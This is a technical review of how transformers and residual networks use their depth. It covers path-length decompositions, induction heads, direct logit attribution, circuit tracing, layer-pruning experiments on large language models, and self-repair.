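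The length-0 result on the sorting task suggests that scores for isolated paths can mislead. A single letter contains useful information about its place in the order. If ties are broken at random, a letter "a" comes first about 71% of the time. The length-0 path contains the letter's embedding, yet it scored as though it contained nothing useful, likely because the final layer learned to read the embedding together with the outputs of other paths.

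*Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to study paths jointly. It analyses a simplified attention network without skip connections or MLPs, in which every path uses one head per layer. The network's prediction for a new input depends on the input's similarity to the training examples, and the theory computes this similarity for every pair of paths. How much each pair contributes depends on how closely the learned weights along its two paths are correlated. In the limit of an infinitely wide network, the terms for pairs of different paths disappear and all paths count equally. At finite width, training can use those terms to improve predictions. Because all paths in this model have the same length, the theory can't show whether short or long ones matter more, but it shows that a path's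 value can depend on the others.

The choice of tasks may also favour short paths. A letter's place in the sorted order depends on how many of the other letters come before it in the alphabet, and a single attention layer can estimate this by comparing the letter with all the others. Training on such a task does little to develop long paths. The longest paths in these models go through only six attention layers, so the results are only weak evidence about the range of lengths that Veit and colleagues considered effective.

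Transformers used in practice also have MLPs, and because MLPs are nonlinear, the output doesn't split into a sum over paths. Dong and colleagues still extended their bound to these networks by multiplying β by a limit on how much an MLP can amplify differences between its inputs. An MLP that amplifies these differences enough can therefore counteract the collapse. Dong and colleagues think long paths have unused capacity that better designs might exploit.

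### Skip connections do not always prevent collapse

With skip connections, the proof no longer predicts collapse. The path of length 0 carries the original tokens to the output, and if all value weights are zero, the network copies its input. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) argues that residual connections generically prevent collapse, but also points to a proof that they can fail to solve the underlying problem unless the weights are large. With small weights, the tokens stay distinct mainly because the attention blocks hardly change them. Such a network can have many layers yet compute almost the same function as a much shallower one.

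Tokens can also become more alike in relative terms when the part they share grows while their differences stay the same size. If attention is uniform and the weights are random, each attention block adds the same vector to every token. Without normalisation, the squared size of the shared part doubles at each layer, reaching 4,096 times its original value after 12 layers. Multiplying the block outputs by 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, limits this growth to a factor of about 2.6. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) reports that earlier theoretical work found both the collapse and this remedy.

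Collapse also depends on where normalisation is applied. In the same paper, attention-only transformers that normalise the stream after each addition, as the original transformer did, collapsed at large depths. Normalising each block's input instead weakens the later blocks, as De and Smith found for image networks. Everett observed a similar contrast in feed-forward blocks, which don't mix tokens. In these blocks, the gradient lost its variety of directions when normalisation followed the addition, but the decline stopped at a moderate level when the block's input was normalised. In Everett's account, the weakened later blocks remove few directions but also add little to the computation, so this way of avoiding collapse favours short paths.

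Dong and colleagues argued that layer normalisation plays no role in preventing collapse because the value weights could absorb it. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) identified an error in this argument in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*. Normalisation rescales each token separately, so it multiplies the token matrix X from the left, and the value weights cannot absorb it because they multiply X from the right. Wu and colleagues also proved that, with suitable value weights, attention with normalisation can keep tokens distinct at any depth, even without skip connections. With other value weights, such as orthogonal matrices, the tokens can still converge.

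Wu and colleagues also extended the collapse result for pure attention to the masks used in GPT-style models, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The original proof requires every token to attend to every other. Their bound for masked attention is exponential rather than doubly exponential, and it allows slower collapse when attention is restricted to nearby tokens. In pretrained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT models, the token vectors gradually concentrated in a narrow range of directions but kept full rank through all the layers, so complete collapse is not the normal state of a trained transformer.

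Researchers can still make the tokens collapse by weakening the skip connections. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, trained 12- and 24-layer language models with MLPs and normalised block inputs. After 1,500 steps of normal training, they gradually reduced the multiplier on every skip connection from 1 to 0.02. The tokens collapsed when the multiplier reached 0.02 to 0.03, and the models then predicted little better than a model based only on token frequencies. With the skip connections intact, neither increasing weight decay nor starting from larger weights caused a collapse.

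Training could not reverse the collapse while the skip connections remained weak. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) had shown theoretically that collapse makes the gradients of the query and key weights vanish, because changing where a token attends has no effect when all tokens are identical. Hofmann and Mäder measured these vanishing gradients in their collapsed models. Restoring the skip connections immediately brought the gradients back, and the tokens became distinct again with further training, but at the end of the experiment the loss was still 0.21 to 0.56 higher than in healthy models.

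The models were still healthy when the multiplier fell to 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that long paths necessarily collapse. A 12-layer model has 24 blocks, and the multiplier applies once for every block that a path skips. At 0.1, it shrinks the term for a path through four blocks by a factor of 10²⁰ and leaves the path through all 24 unchanged. Hofmann and Mäder did not measure path lengths, and the MLPs may have helped keep the tokens apart. But the tokens remained distinct even though most of the signal must have travelled along long paths, unless the blocks themselves had become extremely weak.

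## Splitting transformer logits by path length

Dong and colleagues tested paths of one length with all the others removed. Elhage and colleagues instead started from the shortest paths in a small language model and measured how much the loss fell as they added longer ones. Their method covers every path and needs only about one run of the model per length. In a two-layer transformer, the longest paths mattered little. However, the method holds the attention patterns fixed, which hides the main way this model uses its second layer.

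### The terms of a two-layer model

The model has two attention layers and no MLPs. With fixed attention patterns and one head per layer, its logits are the four-term expansion from Dong and colleagues' networks multiplied by the unembedding matrix U:

XU + PXWU + P′XW′U + P′PXWW′U

As before, P and W belong to the first-layer head, and P′ and W′ to the second-layer head.

XU is the direct path from the embedding to the logits. It moves no information between tokens, so it can predict the next token only from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

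PXWU and P′XW′U each go through a single head. The head attends from the current token to an earlier one, and that earlier token raises or lowers the logits of possible next tokens. For example, a head that attends from "in" back to "keep" can raise the logit of "mind". Elhage and colleagues call this three-token pattern a skip-trigram. The current token affects where the head attends but not what it copies from there, so a single head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

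The term P′PXWW′U is the path through both heads. Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head because it acts like one head with attention pattern P′P and weights WW′. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, perhaps because virtual heads already supply that information.

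The number of virtual heads grows quickly with depth. GPT-3's 9,216 heads form about 42 million virtual heads made of two heads each and 126 billion made of three.

### Adding one order at a time

The order of a term is the number of heads it goes through, which equals its path length in a model with only attention blocks. Calculating every term separately would be very slow in a deep model. Elhage and colleagues avoid this by running the model several times and reusing the head outputs from one run in the next. A two-layer model needs four runs:

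1. Run the model normally and record every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the recorded patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the logits.
3. Run it with the same patterns, save each head's new output, and add the output saved in run 2 instead. Those saved outputs came from the embeddings alone, so the logits now include the direct path and the single-head terms.
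4. Repeat, adding the outputs saved in run 3. In that run, the second-layer head received the first-layer head's output, so its own output includes the virtual head's term. All the terms are now present, and the loss matches that of the normal run.

The drop in loss from run 2 to run 3 is the marginal effect of the first-order terms, and the drop from run 3 to run 4 is the marginal effect of the second-order terms. Each additional layer requires one more run.

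For example, suppose the text is "once upon a" and both heads attend to the previous token. The numbers in the table are invented and show how much higher the logit of "time" is than the logit of its only competitor.

| Run | Information available at "a" | Margin for "time" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "a", by the direct path | −2 | 2.13 |
| 3 | also "upon", through either head | 1 | 0.31 |
| 4 | also "once", through both heads in sequence | 2 | 0.13 |

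The first-order terms add three times as much to the margin as the second-order term, but they reduce the loss by nearly ten times as much (1.81 versus 0.19), because the loss falls more slowly once the prediction is mostly right. If the virtual head's term came straight after the direct path, it would reduce the loss by 0.81. The method always adds shorter paths first, so it tends to favour them when paths of different lengths support the same prediction.

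In the real model, Elhage and colleagues found that the second-order terms had "a pretty small marginal effect". The weights had already suggested that each virtual head was weak, and this result showed that their combined effect was also small. Among the first-order terms, those from the second layer mattered most. Elhage and colleagues concluded that anyone studying such a model should focus on the direct path and individual heads, but warned that virtual heads might be much more important in larger models.

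This is better evidence for short paths than the scores of isolated paths, because it includes every path and measures what the longer ones add to the shorter ones. But it counts only the paths along which heads move information, and leaves out what determines where the heads attend.

### Query, key and value composition

An attention head reads the residual stream to compute a query from the current token, and a key and a value from each token it could attend to. The match between the query and the keys determines the attention pattern, and the values are the information the head moves. Elhage and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of composition, in which an earlier head's output affects a later head's queries, keys or values. Only value composition creates virtual attention heads. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*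 (2025) explains that query and key composition change where information comes from, while value composition changes the information itself.

The attention score between tokens i and j is xᵢᵀMxⱼ, where M combines the query and key weights. In the second layer, each stream vector x is the sum of an embedding e and the first-layer head's output h, so the score has four parts:

eᵢᵀMeⱼ + hᵢᵀMeⱼ + eᵢᵀMhⱼ + hᵢᵀMhⱼ

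The part with only hᵢ comes from query composition, the part with only hⱼ from key composition, and the last part from both together.

If the attention patterns are not fixed, a two-layer model with one head per layer has ten terms rather than four, according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024). The direct path and the first-layer head contribute one term each. The second-layer head contributes the other eight, because its query, key and value can each come from the embedding or the first-layer head.

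| What the second-layer head takes from the first | Terms | Heads in sequence | Length with fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Query, key or both | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Value, with or without query and key | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The scores split exactly into these parts, but the attention weights computed from them do not, because the softmax is nonlinear. Holding the attention patterns fixed avoids this problem, but it means counting the three terms in the middle row as paths of length 1. According to the same introduction, an expansion like this is useful only if a few terms account for most of the result, which researchers have to check by experiment.

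### Induction heads

The most important composition in Elhage and colleagues' model is in that middle row. It produces induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. A first-layer head attends from each token to the one before it, so at "Sally" it adds the information that the previous token was "Aunt". A second-layer head uses this information in its keys, so its query at the second "Aunt" matches the key at "Sally". The head therefore attends to "Sally" and raises that token's logit.

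Elhage and colleagues found that the heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help. The heads developed only in models with at least two attention layers, and were the mechanism these small models used to improve later predictions based on earlier text.

In the order-by-order ablation, an induction head's contribution has length 1 because the value goes from the embedding of "Sally" through one head to the logits. The first-layer head affects only the keys, and run 1 has already recorded the attention pattern they produce. Run 3 can therefore predict "Sally" even though it adds only the outputs of heads that received no other head's output. If the second-layer head calculated its attention pattern from the embeddings alone, it would find no match at "Sally". Induction heads without a match attend to the first token and do almost nothing.

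The small effect of the second-order terms therefore shows only that value composition is unimportant in this model, as Elhage and colleagues emphasise. The larger contribution from second-layer heads fits this reading, because without any composition a two-layer model would be equivalent to a one-layer model with more heads.

Elhage and colleagues also estimated composition from the weights. For each pair of heads, they multiplied the relevant weight matrices and compared the product's size with the sizes of the separate matrices. Their original diagram showed only key composition, all of it with a single first-layer head. They later found a bug in the software behind this diagram, and the corrected version shows more composition, mainly because two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected no other diagram, so the loss measurements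 are still valid, but the model makes more use of its two layers than the original diagram suggested.

Elhage and colleagues point out that variants of the ablation could isolate query or key composition. In a simple variant, every run would calculate its own attention patterns from the contents of its stream. Run 3 would then contain only what heads can do with the embeddings, and the induction head would first contribute in run 4. This would also work with MLPs, since reusing saved outputs doesn't require the blocks to be linear. Each run would allow chains one block longer, so the losses would show how much a model depends on long chains of every kind. However, blocks in the early runs would receive inputs unlike those in training, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

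### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution multiplies one component's output by the unembedding matrix to find what that component adds to the logits. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, separates this from the component's effect on later layers. If a head outputs a, and R(a) is what the later blocks compute from it, then

(a + R(a))U = aU + R(a)U

aU is the direct effect and R(a)U is the indirect effect, ignoring the final normalisation.

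*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies the method to a transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles. Some heads in the middle layers specialise in particular rows, columns or boxes. One such head gathers information about the digits already in its columns, then directly lowers the logits of those digits and raises the logits of the missing ones. The paper also replaces the outputs of specialised heads with their averages and measures the change in the logits for illegal moves. This test includes indirect effects.

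A component's large direct effect can come through long paths, because its input includes the outputs of earlier layers. For example, suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at 1, block 1 adds twice its input, and block 2 adds three times its input. Block 1 outputs 2, so block 2 receives 3 and outputs 9, for a total of 12. Direct logit attribution assigns 9 to block 2, although only 3 of that comes straight from the original input and the other 6 has passed through block 1. It assigns 2 to block 1, although deleting block 1 would lower the total by 8.

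Direct logit attribution also misses effects that pass through attention patterns. It attributes the whole increase in the "Sally" logit to the second-layer induction head, and none of it to the first-layer head that made the increase possible. A model could therefore be using very long paths even if all the large direct effects come from its last few layers.

### Models with MLPs

Few studies have measured contributions by path length in transformers with MLPs, and those that have count length in different ways.

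Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied the individual neurons inside MLPs. CLIP is a model that matches images with text, and it can classify an image by choosing the class name that fits it best. Earlier work had found that its MLPs have almost constant direct effects, so direct logit attribution reveals little about what their neurons do. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measured each neuron's second-order effect, which goes from the neuron through one later attention head to the output. For each image token and each later head, this effect is

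activation × attention weight × fixed vector

The activation and the attention weight come from a normal run. The fixed vector depends only on the model's weights and is the direction in which the neuron changes the output through that head. The sum of these products is the neuron's total second-order effect.

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in a layer of a 12-layer CLIP image model with their averages over about 5,000 images. ImageNet accuracy fell most when they did this to layers 8 to 10, which come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Much of what those attention layers contribute to the output therefore seems to originate in the MLPs before them. Each neuron's second-order effect was significant in fewer than 2% of images.

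This is value composition between an MLP and an attention head, so the weak value composition in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model does not generalize to larger models with MLPs. "Second-order" here describes only the route from the neuron to the output, not the whole path from the image, since a neuron in layer 9 already depends on eight earlier layers.

Averaging the second-order effects of layer 9's neurons left accuracy at 29.6%. When Gandelsman and colleagues instead averaged the neurons' activations and let the later layers respond, accuracy was 52.3%, even though this disrupts every route from those neurons, including the second-order ones. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later components compensate for the loss of an earlier one. Alternatively, longer routes may normally cancel part of the second-order effect, so that disrupting both does less harm. In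 either case, the damage from removing a set of path terms can overstate how much the model depends on the components that produce them.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured path length from the input tokens to the logits. They trained a replacement for a language model's MLPs, made of features that are mostly inactive and often correspond to recognisable concepts. For each prompt, they fixed the attention patterns and normalisation factors and added error terms to correct the replacement's mistakes. This produced a graph connecting tokens, features, error terms and logits. For a prompt that asks for the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", one path goes from the word "Digital" to features for its first letter, then to a feature for "DAG" and then to the logit.

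The effective path length is the average number of connections in a path from tokens to logits, with each path weighted by the product of the connection strengths along it. These strengths are absolute values, scaled so that the connections into each node add up to 1. The effective path length was 2.3 when each feature could write to its own layer and all later ones, and 3.7 when each could write only to its own layer. A typical path therefore went through only one to three features.

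The gap between 2.3 and 3.7 shows how much the measured path length depends on the choice of features. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, the single-layer features formed a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each amplifying the next. The cross-layer method collapsed these into features in layer 1. The longer path better matches how MLPs connect in the original model, since each MLP writes only to its own layer. But repeated amplification of one concept looks more like the gradual refinement seen in image networks than like seven different steps of reasoning.

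Both averages probably understate the path lengths in the original model. When influence is traced backwards from the logits, some of it ends at error terms, which have no inputs in the graph. Only 61% of the influence led back to the tokens when the graph used cross-layer features, and only 37% when it used single-layer features. The averages cover only this part, and this favours short paths because each extra step is another chance to reach an error term. If 20% of the influence were lost at every step, a path with two steps would keep 64% of its influence and a path with seven would keep 21%. A single connection can also go through several attention heads in sequence, and the path length doesn't include those heads.

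Experiments on the underlying model give the graphs some support. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed individual features and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence the graph predicted and the actual effect on other features. One layer after a change, its effects in the replacement model were also similar to those in the original model, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore least reliable for long paths, which are the most relevant ones here.

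As in the two-layer model, holding attention patterns fixed means these graphs don't show why the model attended where it did. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph simply connected "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph connected the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 but left out how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

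Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. The method is the same as splitting xᵢᵀMxⱼ into four parts, except that each stream vector is a sum of many features. In the "Aunt Sally" example, one set of heads moved information about "Aunt" to the token "Sally", where it appeared as a feature for names of aunts and uncles. A second set attended from the later "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because of that feature.

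To check this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the feature's strength only where it affected the attention scores, in roughly 3–10% of the heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it, so the change in output must have come from the attention patterns. An effect that looked like a single direct connection therefore depended on at least two attention heads in sequence. Other heads partly compensated for the intervention. When the researchers held those heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to get the same result.

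GPT-2 also relies on attention patterns that earlier heads have shaped. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) maps how the model's heads affect each other's attention scores during indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An analysis that holds attention patterns fixed would miss all of these connections, most of which belonged to a route that affected the model's performance on the task.

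Including these effects in an average path length is harder, because the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoided this growth by connecting features only between adjacent layers. Every path from the first layer to the last then has the same number of connections, so counting them can't distinguish short paths from long ones. However, each connection splits into one part that goes through attention, one that goes through the MLP and one that skips both. Weighting paths by these parts, and also following the routes that set the attention scores, could give an effective path length that includes all three kinds of composition.

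## Intervening on the layers of large language models

Veit and colleagues tested image networks by deleting whole blocks, and researchers have since run similar experiments on large language models. Removing one layer from a language model removes two blocks, attention and an MLP. The results seem to conflict, because a model can lose many of its layers and still do well on multiple-choice tests, yet removing a single layer can ruin its arithmetic.

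### What pruning breaks

Much of the early evidence came from pruning, which removes layers to reduce the compute needed to run a model. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers in 2024 with little effect on MMLU scores. Other studies from the same period, including *Transformer Layers as Painters*, skipped layers, swapped them or ran them in parallel. Models still performed well on most tasks as long as the first and last layers stayed in place. The exception in all of these studies was mathematics, such as the school-level word problems in GSM8K.

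Later work has shown that this exception is serious. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, pruned Qwen3-8B by removing the layers whose output differed least from their input. The model's MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems that require thousands of tokens of reasoning, was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone.

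Reasoning models normally do better when they can write more before answering. Qwen3-8B still showed this improvement with one layer removed, but with two or three removed its accuracy fell sharply and extra tokens hardly helped. Pruned models often got stuck repeating a deduction or expressing doubt about a correct one. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions recovered some accuracy, but the gap to the original model still widened as the token limit rose.

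If removing layers makes a model fail on long problems, those layers didn't necessarily do anything complicated, because small errors add up. If each token has a 0.01% chance of a fatal mistake, a 1,000-token solution has a 90% chance of avoiding one. At 0.1% per token, that chance falls to 37%.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, largely ruled out this explanation for simple arithmetic. They removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B, posed 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, and scored only the first token of each answer. Accuracy dropped substantially when they removed a layer near the middle. In a Qwen model, removing layer 23 sharply increased unbalanced parentheses in code. The critical layers differed between models and tasks. Summaries of news articles mostly stayed good. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in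 Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also reports sharp drops on GSM8K when middle or deep layers are removed.

Retraining restores accuracy much better on multiple-choice tests than on generated answers. With a quarter of its layers removed, Llama recovered nearly 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice tests and 63% on generated answers. Shrestha and colleagues then trained all the remaining weights of pruned models on GSM8K solutions written by the original models. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5% (79.3% before pruning), and Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2% (89.4% before pruning). Most of their experiments used modest amounts of data and computing power, so they don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

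The choice of test therefore explains much of the apparent conflict. A multiple-choice exam only requires the right option to score higher than a few others, so a model can lose a lot of precision before its answer changes.

### What depends on a skipped layer

Csordás and colleagues looked inside the model to see what a missing layer affects. Their main experiments used ten GSM8K problems and Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They first ran the model normally and recorded c_ℓ, the vector that each layer ℓ adds to the residual stream. Then they skipped one layer, let all the later layers respond, and recorded the new contributions c̃_ℓ. The effect on layer ℓ is

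‖c_ℓ − c̃_ℓ‖ / ‖c_ℓ‖

A value of 0 means that the later layer did what it did before, and a value of 1 means that the change was as large as the layer's normal contribution. The measurement uses the highest value over all tokens and problems, because an average could hide a layer that matters only occasionally. This makes low values more convincing, although ten problems can't cover every rare use.

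Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, but changed the output probabilities about as much. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the late layers do important work largely independently of each other.

In the extreme case, this would mean that every late layer reads roughly the same state, the one at the model's midpoint. The longest path that matters would then go through the first 40 layers and one later layer, or up to 82 of the model's 160 blocks. That is still far longer than the paths that dominate gradient measurements. The experiment doesn't show how long a typical path through the first half is.

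In a second version, Csordás and colleagues chose a position in the text, skipped a layer only up to that position, and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the model now had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the top. The late layers apparently refine the current prediction rather than compute intermediate results for later tokens.

Some decline with depth is inevitable in this test, because a layer can affect later positions only through attention in the layers above it. The last layer therefore can't affect them at all. But this would produce a gradual decline, and the measured effect dropped sharply around the middle layers.

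The test also keeps the text fixed. When a model generates text, each token it chooses becomes part of the input for later tokens, so late layers can influence everything that follows by changing that choice. They may therefore contribute almost nothing to future tokens in this experiment but still determine whether a long solution remains correct.

Several other measurements changed at about the same depth:

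- Contributions became smaller relative to the residual stream, especially those of attention blocks.
- The cosine between a layer's contribution and the stream turned from mostly negative to positive, which suggests a shift from erasing features to strengthening them.
- Predictions read from the stream with the logit lens began to resemble the final ones.

Qwen 3 32B does not follow this pattern. Its early layers did not seem to build on each other's results from earlier tokens. The model began to combine information across tokens at around layer 40, where a single layer drew on features from many previous ones. Composition may therefore happen later in this model than in Llama.

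### Comparing models of different depth

A deeper model could use its extra layers to do new kinds of computation or to do the same computation in smaller steps. To find out which, Csordás and colleagues compared two Qwen 2.5 models, a small one with 28 layers and 1.5 billion parameters and a large one with 48 layers and 14 billion. They trained a separate linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one, 1,344 in all, and measured how well each map predicted the large model's state.

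Csordás and colleagues found that the best matches between the 28-layer model and the 48-layer model were at the same relative depth, such as layer 14 of the small model and layer 24 of the large one. They concluded that the large model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers, because the small model should predict the large model's last 20 layers poorly if those layers did something new.

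This fits the earlier calculation for blocks of strength c/n, where the average path length stays at c however many blocks there are. But the evidence comes from a single pair of models, which also differ in width. Overall prediction error could also miss a new computation that affects only a few directions of the stream, since such a computation would barely raise it.

Harder problems did not shift the computation to later layers either. Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, the average position of a model's layers, with each layer weighted by its effect on future tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to chain to answer a question. Each level of difficulty had only 20 examples.

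How a model is trained may affect its use of depth more than its architecture does. Fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter Llama model on arithmetic barely changed its use of depth, but small transformers trained on arithmetic from the start used more layers for later steps of a calculation. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that models that gained layers during training had higher depth scores in nearly all its comparisons. Csordás and colleagues found that, across 132 publicly available models, deeper ones performed better even after allowing for width, so extra layers are evidently useful even if they mainly divide the computation into smaller steps.

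### Putting a number on effective depth

In these studies, effective depth means the number of layers that add new computation rather than only refine the prediction. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, proposed three ways to locate the boundary between these two kinds of layers. The first uses the layer where the average cosine similarity between contributions and the residual stream turns from negative to positive. The other two use the logit lens. One finds where the divergence from the final probabilities falls below half its maximum, and the other finds where the overlap between a layer's five most likely tokens and the final five first exceeds 0.3.

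The table shows effective depth on GSM8K as a fraction of total depth. In each pair, the first figure is for a Qwen-2.5 base model and the second is for a version trained to write long chains of reasoning.

| Parameters | Layers | Cosine | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.82 / 0.07 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.43 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.93 |
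| 14 billion | 48 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.94 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.92 |

Hu and colleagues concluded that larger models have more effective layers but use about the same fraction of their depth. Reasoning training didn't consistently raise that fraction. They suggested that reasoning models do better because they write more intermediate steps, not because they compute more deeply for each token.

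The measures are too crude to settle this. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can be unstable, and the value of 0.07 is a clear example. The measures also give different estimates of how much depth goes unused. In the 32-billion-parameter base model, the cosine measure leaves 17 layers for refinement and the overlap measure only four. It is questionable to call the 13 layers before layer 61 ineffective if the five leading tokens hardly resemble the final ones until layer 60 of 64.

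Results for task difficulty are similarly mixed. Hu and colleagues compared GSM8K with AIME 2024 and with HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, and found no consistent difference. But in all three 14-billion-parameter models, the cosine changed sign three or four layers later on AIME than on HellaSwag. The 32-billion-parameter models showed no such shift on the logit-lens measures. There may be a small effect that these measures can't reliably detect.

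In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues used the tuned lens, which applies a learned linear correction at each layer before reading out a prediction. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions changed by the last layer.

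When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first became the top-ranked token at around layer 5 on average, whereas nouns and verbs did so closer to layer 20. For facts with three-token answers, the first token emerged at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict once the earlier ones are known, as with "York" after "New". In multiple-choice questions, the models narrowed their predictions to the valid options in roughly the first half of their layers, and then chose between them.

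The model's default guess is a common word, so it will sometimes be right early by luck. But the pattern was similar when Gupta and colleagues recorded the last time the correct token reached a given rank. The early preference for the most common token also remained when the lens was made to learn much less from that token.

These results need not contradict Hu and colleagues, who averaged over whole datasets. Two tasks can have similar proportions of easy and hard tokens even if one task's problems are harder overall. The results of Gupta and colleagues also limit how long the paths for easy tokens need to be. If the right word is readable after five layers, no path to it needs to go through more than the ten blocks in those layers. A word that becomes readable only at layer 27 could still depend mainly on short paths through late blocks.

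### Why late layers change the stream so little

Part of the explanation is that the residual stream grows. Most language models use pre-normalisation, which normalises each block's input but not the stream itself. As De and Smith found for image networks, each new output is then a smaller share of the total, which favours short paths. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that after L layers with independent outputs of equal size, the next output would need to be about √L times as large to overwrite the stream. An output of the usual size that is perpendicular to the stream turns it by 27 degrees after four layers but only 6 degrees after 80.

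Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that many late layers seem dispensable because the variance of the residual stream grows with depth. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that this growth is at least linear and at most exponential. If it is exponential, the deepest blocks pass their input on almost unchanged. In a trained LLaMA2-7B, the derivative of the later blocks did approach the identity matrix. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also measured variance growing with depth during training.

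Which layers look dispensable depends partly on how the architecture scales their outputs. Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in the placement of normalisation. With pre-normalisation, removing most layers after the first did little harm. When normalisation followed each addition, the early layers were dispensable and the later ones mattered.

But growth can't fully explain the decline in layers' relative contributions. A model can learn to compensate by producing larger outputs in its later layers, although weight decay discourages this. Steady growth would also make the decline steady, whereas Csordás and colleagues measured a sharp drop around the middle of Llama.

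The remedy proposed by Sun and colleagues multiplies the normalised input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ. It improved training loss in models from 130 million to seven billion parameters, but the reason is less clear. If each block's output is proportional to its normalised input and outputs are independent, as at the start of training, the 32nd block accounts for 1/33, or 3%, of the stream's variance without the remedy. With it, the block adds a variance of only 1/32 to a total of about 5, so its share falls to 0.6%. Any increase in the late layers' influence must therefore arise during training. In a later comparison, *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that models with this remedy got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-normalised models kept improving up to 256.

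Small changes also don't imply unused layers. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculated a different kind of effective depth from how similar the stream is at every pair of layers. It ranges from 1, if all the states are alike, to the number of layers, if they are all unrelated. Suppose every layer adds something completely new, of equal size and unrelated to everything before it. The states after layers ℓ and m, with ℓ the smaller, then share ℓ of their m parts, and their similarity is ℓ/m. After layers 40 and 41 it is 0.98. Averaging over all pairs gives an effective depth of

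2L / (L + 1)

which is always below 2. A 32-layer model would score 1.94 even if none of its layers repeated any work. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 1.5 after training and 1.1 with random weights. Gahtan and colleagues therefore warn against reading such low values as evidence that a model uses only a few layers. The warning also applies to pruning methods that treat a layer as redundant because its output resembles its input.

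### Self-repair

The effect of removing a layer can also understate the layer's importance, because later layers change their outputs in response. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the most likely token with its total effect. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with one from a different prompt, let the change affect all later layers, and recorded how much the logit changed.

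For most layers and prompts, the total effect of replacing a layer's output was smaller than the direct effect, even though the replacement can also disrupt later layers that use that output. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of the attention block in layer 18, for example, the attention block in layer 20 contributed more than usual. This compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a block that normally adds 2 to the logit would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

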